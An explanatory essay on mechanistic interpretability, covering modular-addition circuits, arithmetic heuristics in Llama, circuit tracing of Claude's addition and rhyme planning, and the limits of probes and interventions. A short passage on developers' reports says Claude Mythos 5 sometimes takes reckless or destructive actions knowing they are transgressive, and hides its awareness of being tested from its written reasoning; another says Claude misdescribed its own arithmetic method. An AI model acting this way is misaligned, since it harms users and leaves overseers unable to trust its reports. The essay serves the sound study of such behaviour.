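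This method has a weakness that the clock method lacks. On a single circle, the network can't distinguish some pairs of numbers that have different sums. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 add up to 8, and 2 and 8 add up to 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. The network makes up for this by using several circles, because numbers opposite each other on one are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 33 per cent, and it got every sum wrong when the two numbers were certain distances apart. With three circles, the pizza network reached 91 per cent, while the clock network answered every sum correctly.

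Accuracy therefore can't reveal which method an undamaged network uses, even if a tester tries all 3,481 possible sums. The scores that the network gives to the candidates can:

`clock score = cos(a + b − c)`

`pizza score = |cos((a − b) / 2)| × cos(a + b − c)`

The extra factor makes the pizza network less confident when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. In the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula. The scores helped distinguish the two methods when checking whether the answers were correct could not, just as response times helped show how people compare rotated shapes.

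The method depended on the network's design. The clock method adds angles, which requires multiplying numbers together, and attention makes that easy. The pizza method needs to do little more than remove minus signs. As the researchers gave attention a larger role, networks switched abruptly from the pizza to the clock. Other networks mixed the two, and many used neither. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only about a third arranged the numbers in circles at all. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a single, more abstract method behind these differences.

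### Partial rules in language models

Researchers trained those small networks only to add, but a language model learns arithmetic along with everything else, and its circuit is less tidy. Nikankin and colleagues found that, in Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, or 1.5 per cent of the layer's neurons, were enough for most of the model's arithmetic. Most of these neurons followed a simple rule. One was active in subtraction problems whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even.

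Several rules together can give an answer that none of them gives alone. Suppose one neuron favours answers from 150 to 180, another those that end in 8, and a third those from 130 to 165. Only 158 satisfies all three. The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics", or collection of rules of thumb, and concludes that the model neither memorises every sum nor follows one general procedure.

To test this, the team switched off the neurons that followed a particular rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and less on others. It didn't fall to zero, because other rules still supported the right answer. When the team switched off neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem, the model usually failed.

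The researchers also studied the problems that Llama3-8B got wrong. The model had plenty of relevant rules for these problems, but together the rules gave the correct answer too little support. Unlike the carrying method that children learn, which works for numbers of any length, a collection of partial rules may fail on numbers that training didn't cover. This limit applies when a model answers at once. Newer models can also write out the steps or run a program, so the partial rules in Llama3-8B don't show that current systems are bad at arithmetic.

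Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a more orderly account of similar models. They found that the models represent numbers on a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. On a staircase with ten steps to a turn, a number's height shows roughly how large it is, and its position around the turn gives the last digit, so 27 is directly below 37. The models combine the height with four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

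To test whether a model uses the helix, the researchers gave GPT-J, an older open model, a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced that number's activations with the helix for the right one. This raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the right number's actual activations, so the helix contained most of what the model needed. GPT-J moves the helices for the two numbers to the last position, builds a new helix for their sum, and produces the answer from it.

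The researchers don't know exactly how the model builds the new helix. They suspect it uses the same trigonometric rule as the small network, but they couldn't isolate that step. The helix also explained less of what the model did in other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, and GPT-J got only about 80 per cent of the sums right.

The two accounts seem to conflict, even though both teams studied the models GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. The disagreement may be partly about how to describe the same neurons, because a neuron that responds to every tenth number looks like a rule about last digits when researchers examine it alone, and like part of a circle when they examine it with its neighbours. Nikankin and colleagues think circles are only part of a more complicated mechanism, while Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the clock method may be one of several that a model uses together.

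### How Claude added 36 and 59

In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced this kind of calculation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). The model's neurons were hard to interpret because many seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so the team trained a replacement for the layers of neurons. It consisted of 30 million features, units that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. For a given question, the team could then draw a graph of which features had influenced which others on the way to the answer.

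The graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates the real one, so the researchers test its predictions on the real model. For instance, Claude correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that Claude first identified the state as Texas and then found the capital, rather than relying only on a memorised answer. To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, and Claude answered "Sacramento". The graph also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so Claude was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

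For 36 + 59, the graph showed two paths at once:

| Path | What its features represent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This fits both earlier accounts, since the paths resemble rules about the answer's range and last digit, and also the height of the staircase and the position around its turn.

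Claude used the same features for addition in very different kinds of text. One feature that responds to adding a 6 and a 9 was active in a list of references, where Claude was about to give the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead. This is better evidence of a reusable method than another correct sum would be, because the reference doesn't present an explicit addition problem.

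### What Claude said about its method

The researchers then asked Claude how it had reached 95. Claude described the method schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers had also traced the calculation for this wording of the question and found the same two paths as before.

Lindsey and colleagues explain that Claude learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its training improved whatever internal process produced correct sums. It learned to explain addition from text in which people describe how they add, and people usually describe carrying. A model's false account of its own workings is not evidence that it lacks intelligence. Anthropic points out in a summary of the research that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work.

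The example weakens a common check on models' explanations of their answers. When Beger and colleagues asked models for the rule behind a puzzle, they checked whether the stated rule led to the model's answer, and it usually did. Claude's explanation would pass the same check, because carrying the 1 does give 95. Agreement shows only that a method could have produced the answer. To find out which method the model used, a tester needs either a problem on which the two methods would give different results or evidence from inside the network.

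Claude gave this explanation after it had already answered. A model that writes out its steps before answering can read them back and use them, so they may influence the answer. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses circuit tracing to look for sentences in the written reasoning that don't match the model's internal computation.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

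A language model produces one word or part of a word at a time, so it is natural to assume that it never plans further ahead. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected it to write most of the line freely and look for a rhyme at the end.

As Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added features for an unrelated word, either "rabbit" or "green", to 25 other poems, the line ended in that word 70 per cent of the time, and Claude usually changed the rest of the line to suit it. In the original couplet, such changes worked only when made at the line break.

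These experiments show that Claude planned the rhyme in some poems, much as Leela's network looks ahead in some chess positions. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may have improvised the rhymes in the others, or the replacement model may have lacked features for the planned words.

A tester who finds planning in one language model can't assume that another plans in the same way, even if both can rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that changes at the line break could alter the rhyme in Google's Gemma2 9B but not in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), strengthening the features for a different rhyme changed the ending in the larger Qwen-3 models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes and found that information about the coming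 rhyme became more concentrated at the line break as Gemma-3 models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

Tracing takes a lot of work and often fails to give a satisfying explanation. Lindsey and colleagues got one for only about a quarter of the questions they tried, and even the successes they published capture only a small part of what the model does. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that drawing the graph for one simple question about an image takes 20 minutes on a high-end AI chip. At 20 minutes a token, tracing the 130 billion tokens of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search would take one chip about five million years. Researchers would trace only a few important steps, but they would first have to identify them.

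One way to choose what to trace is to look for points where the model is uncertain. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, found that models writing out logical deductions step by step were least confident when they had to select a premise, decide whether they had enough premises, or choose a rule to apply. The researchers then identified attention heads that affect these decisions. *ADAG* (2026) describes a system that traces a circuit, groups its parts and writes a description of each group without human help.

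Some researchers now think replacement models may be unnecessary. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most neurons can be understood directly, even in models with trillions of parameters. He blames much of the earlier confusion on poor tools and the design of an old image network. He calls this a working hypothesis, but Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, support it with evidence that researchers can briefly describe the roles of neurons in language models and use those descriptions to predict when the neurons will be active.

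Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. For example, one neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John, the author of the fourth Gospel, and it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. If this holds widely, researchers could trace circuits in the model itself without worrying about how well a replacement model matches it.

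### Internal evidence in developers' reports

At least one developer, Anthropic, already uses internal evidence when it evaluates new models. It experimented with attribution graphs, the kind used to trace 36 + 59, in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Its report on Claude Mythos Preview has a section on the model's internal workings, which covers large-scale monitoring of activations during training.

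Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wants, and that analyses of the model's internal activity indicate it "is aware that these actions are transgressive" as it takes them. A tester who saw only the behaviour could hardly establish this, and might conclude that the model had failed to recognise the harm. "Aware" is the company's interpretation of the internal activity, and doesn't imply that the model is conscious.

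Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 often recognises that it is being tested or graded but doesn't always mention this in its written reasoning. A tester who reads only what the model writes would miss some of these cases.

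## What internal evidence cannot settle

When Anthropic describes a model as "aware" that an action is wrong, it is interpreting numbers that represent the network's activity. Researchers can misread those numbers just as testers can misread a score, so their methods for studying the network need controls as strict as those for behavioural tests.

### Information the network does not use

A probe can find information in a network that the network does not use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, they put every main verb in the past tense so that tense could not help with any decision. A probe of the networks trained on this data could still tell past from present in other sentences about 80 per cent of the time, against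 50 per cent for guessing. It did about as well on networks trained on the same amount of ordinary text.

Much of this information was there from the start, because the networks began with a list of numbers for each word that came from earlier training on other text. When they started with random numbers instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to between 60 and 63 per cent.

A network can also use activations that a probe reads poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied a network that divides an image into a grid of patches and counts the black shapes in it. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from a patch containing a shape more than 90 per cent of the time, but replacing that patch's activations with those from another image didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, yet the same replacement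 could change the answer from 1 to 2. A researcher with only a probe would have looked for the counting mechanism in the wrong layers.

The same gap appears in language models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that separates true statements from false ones, and reports that the features most closely aligned with the probe need not be the ones the model uses. Removing features chosen partly by how active they were changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as removing the most closely aligned ones, but still in only 17.6 per cent of cases.

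Interventions are the usual remedy, but they can also mislead, because disabling part of a model can impair an ability even if that part doesn't hold the relevant knowledge. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small Qwen model to choose between two capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the values they had taken for other capital questions, the preference hardly changed. Their values were nearly the same for every question, so they are unlikely to have carried information about any particular country.

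### One network, many explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a network small enough to examine completely has only one correct explanation. They trained tiny networks to compute XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to do this, including:

- `(A or B) and not (A and B)`
- `(A and not B) or (B and not A)`

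Both always give the same answer, so a tester would have to look inside a network to find out which one it uses. The main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each. A search of every possible circuit in it found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, which makes more than 45,000 explanations in total.

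An invented neuron shows how the number grows so large. Its activity equals the number of inputs that are true:

| True inputs | Activity | "On" means above 0.5 | "On" means above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Off | Off |
| One | 1 | On | Off |
| Both | 2 | On | On |

The neuron computes "A or B" if a researcher chooses the lower cut-off and "A and B" if they choose the higher one. The neuron itself has no cut-off, because it passes on its full numerical output, and the researcher can often interpret the later neurons to suit either choice. Three neurons with two workable readings each could give eight explanations.

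The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Networks that had to learn several functions at once had fewer interpretations, which offers some hope for language models, but the decline levelled off after four functions.

Language models also have this problem in some form. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied how GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to". It found two circuits that each chose the right name every time. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96.

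The full model may not use both circuits. The researchers found the second by searching more than 32,000 connections and penalising any overlap with the first, so the search may have assembled a circuit that works alone but does little in the intact model. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, including most of the second, accuracy fell to about 46 per cent, roughly what guessing between the two names would give. The second circuit therefore does not simply take over from the first.

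Different circuits can also carry out the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a copying task, in which a model that has seen A B C D and then sees A B C again should continue with D. Circuits found with rare words looked different from those found with common ones, but they largely worked on each other's words. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits achieved at least 99 per cent of a circuit's performance. The circuits differed mostly in which dispensable connections the search had kept. The team's tests did detect the difference in small networks that used two separate mechanisms.

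A researcher who finds one circuit can therefore say that it is enough for the task, but not that it is the only one. A claim about the computation may still be sound if it holds for every circuit that works. The XOR networks are a harder case, because the explanations of them describe different computations.

### Fitting an algorithm to any network

Some researchers begin with an algorithm and look for it in the network. For the sentence about Anna and Ben, the algorithm might first record the order of the names and then pick the right name. The researchers train a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, here the order of the names. Then they swap that variable between two sentences and check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm's would.

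Whether a network can be matched to an algorithm depends on how complicated the map between them may be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, with no limit on complexity, such a map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that performs it. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer keeps all the information about the input. In the paper's experiments, flexible maps achieved perfect scores even on language models with random weights. Such maps also matched the algorithm to small trained models that couldn't do the task.

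In such cases the map does the computation that the researchers credit to the network. With a long enough codebook, someone could decode a shopping list from a page of Shakespeare, but the list would come from the codebook. Sutter and his colleagues found two signs of this. A simple linear map fitted well only once the model had learned the task, and a flexible map failed on names not in its training data.

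The edits to Othello-GPT's internal board do well by both standards. They worked with a linear probe, and they led to the right moves even on boards that no game could reach. But nobody has shown that networks store everything linearly, so a researcher who allows only simple maps may miss real mechanisms.

Another control is to compare a probe's results with those from an untrained network, as the Othello researchers did. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions, because it made so many comparisons that some succeeded by chance. The paper reports a similar result for language models, in which a probe could partly tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones even though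 the model's weights were random. Comparison with untrained networks removed some false discoveries made with probes and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. The paper recommends the same comparison for other methods.

### The microprocessor experiment

Controls can't guarantee that a method will reveal what a researcher wants to know. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this by applying methods for studying brains to a machine that engineers already understood. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, a nearly identical version of which ran Atari's game console. In a simulation, they could record the activity of any of its 3,510 transistors, or remove any of them, while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

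"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes removing transistors one at a time from a simulated chip that ran three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were each necessary for only one or two of the games. The transistors form simple parts such as adders, and removing one stops a game if the game needs that part while starting up. A researcher might wrongly conclude from these results that the chip has transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

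They then looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel, much as neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to light. A few matched it closely. But the researchers knew from the chip's design that none of the five they presented had a direct role in setting the brightness.

A third method used past activity in one region to predict activity in another. It correctly indicated that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results. But it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers while the chip was starting Pitfall.

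All these methods found patterns, but none revealed what electrical engineering students learn about such a chip, namely that it fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers to a unit that adds or subtracts them, and stores the result.

Removing a transistor is similar to switching off a neuron in a network, and the search for brightness resembles a probe. But researchers who study networks can choose simpler tasks. Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. In the studies of modular addition, the networks performed just one such operation. The experiment therefore gives more reason to doubt explanations of a chatbot in conversation than explanations of a small network that adds.

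### How much of a model researchers can explain

A single percentage can't express how much researchers understand about a language model. The arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B accounts for nearly all of the model's performance on simple sums, but none of its work with poems. Anthropic's team got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the questions it chose for Claude 3.5 Haiku. If researchers had a one-in-four chance of explaining each step of a ten-step argument, independently of the other steps, they would explain all ten about once in a million attempts.

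An explanation of one case may not apply to the next. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit for one version of a task can do poorly on another version of the same task. Yavuz changed 12 neurons to make a model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar" when asked who the villain is in the film whose hero is Simba. For questions of this kind, changing the same neurons usually had a similar effect when the question was reworded, but a much weaker effect on questions about other subjects.

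Internal evidence also depends on the level of detail examined. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models. Circuits made of large components were consistent across examples of a task, but were also much the same for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons differed between tasks, but also varied between examples of the same task. The most useful unit may lie between the two, or may not be a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recalls, for example, that researchers in the 1990s described small networks as machines that move between a limited number of states.

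Researchers at the leading companies acknowledge that much remains unsolved. Staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped write *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a survey that Makou and colleagues cite for its catalogue of open problems.

### Which mechanisms count as understanding

Even if we could fully explain how a model answers, we would still have to decide whether that mechanism amounts to reasoning or understanding. The philosopher Alex Grzankowski argues in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* (2024) that intelligence depends on how a system carries out a task. He says the classic examples of unintelligent machines lack flexibility and sensitivity to meaning. He thinks language models are making progress on both, and that the evidence about meaning comes from their internal activity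 rather than from impressive conversations. He doesn't claim to have a full definition of intelligence.

One possible criterion is whether a system uses a compact general rule or a store of cases. The network that adds on a 113-hour clock handles 12,769 pairs of numbers with five circles and one trigonometric method, so it would be odd to call that memorisation.

Gilestro applies a related test to whole language models. Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, and its training text was at least 30 times that size, so the model can't have stored all of it. He adds that it may still have memorised particular passages, and that a file-compression program also shrinks text without understanding it.

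People don't always meet this criterion. Most adults answer 7 × 8 from memory, and nobody concludes that they don't understand multiplication. The criterion also conflicts with another natural one, that the machine should work as people do. The pizza network adds by finding the midpoint between two numbers on a circle. Nobody adds this way, but the method is compact and works for every pair, so the network meets the criterion of using a general rule but not that of using a human method. No further probe or intervention could show which criterion is right.

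The out-of-sample problem therefore applies to internal evidence too. A child who adds by carrying can usually also count out change and notice that a bill is far too high. A network with a perfect carrying circuit might be unable to do either. Expecting it to have these abilities would again mean generalizing from people.

Tests can also overlook intelligence that works in an unfamiliar way. Gilestro suggests that people recognise intelligence in an octopus partly because it can open jars and find its way through mazes, as people can. Fish seem stupid by comparison, although their spatial memory and electrical senses may be cognitive abilities that such tests miss. Grzankowski accepts that a machine might have an alien kind of intelligence, but argues that showing this would require tests designed for the purpose, not tests borrowed from child psychology. That is reasonable, but the designers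 of such tests would still need some idea of what all forms of intelligence have in common.

Researchers can avoid part of this dispute by making narrower claims. They can show that a network keeps track of an Othello board, or that it has a method for adding any two numbers on a clock, without agreeing on whether either counts as understanding.

### Combining internal and behavioural evidence

Gilestro proposes to combine both kinds of evidence using Bayes' rule, so that nobody can ignore a machine's workings when it does well and cite them only to dismiss it. The examiner in the bridge example could do this. After the machine passed, she put the chance that it could reason at 31 per cent. Suppose researchers then report a circuit for reasoning about loads, using a method that finds one in 90 per cent of machines with the ability. How much this should move her depends on how often the method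 also finds one in machines without it:

| Circuit found without the ability | Her new estimate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 31% |
| 60% | 40% |
| 10% | 80% |

These figures assume that the circuit and the pass are independent pieces of evidence. The top row describes a method like the flexible maps, which fitted an algorithm even to models that couldn't do the task. A finding from such a method should not change her estimate.

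A known mechanism has a further use, because it implies what a system will do in cases nobody has tried. The formulas for the clock and pizza methods, for example, make different predictions about which sums are fragile. The table shows three sums on a 12-hour clock, all with the answer 6, for networks that use a single circle. The lead is the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the hour next to it:

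| Sum | Distance between the numbers | Lead, clock method | Lead, pizza method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 3 | 0 hours | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 1 + 5 | 4 hours | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 12 + 6 | 6 hours | 0.13 | 0 |

The three sums should be equally easy with the clock method, but with the pizza method the lead shrinks to zero as the numbers move apart. Removing some of a network's circles, perhaps to reduce the computation it needs, should make errors cluster at particular distances between the numbers in a pizza network but not in a clock network.

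The pizza network's errors did cluster in this way when Zhong and colleagues left it with one circle. If they had been spread evenly, the explanation would have been wrong or incomplete. A tester who knows the mechanism can start with the sums the network is most likely to get wrong, without assuming that they are the same sums people find hard.

Leela's chess network would allow a similar test. Its late layers seem to favour safe play and so discard some winning sacrifices. This explanation began with puzzles that the network got wrong, so it needs checking on new ones. A tester could pair new puzzles that require equally deep look-ahead, one won by a sacrifice and the other by a safe move. If the explanation is right, the network should fail more often on the sacrifices, and reducing the weight it gives to the opponent's threats should narrow the gap.
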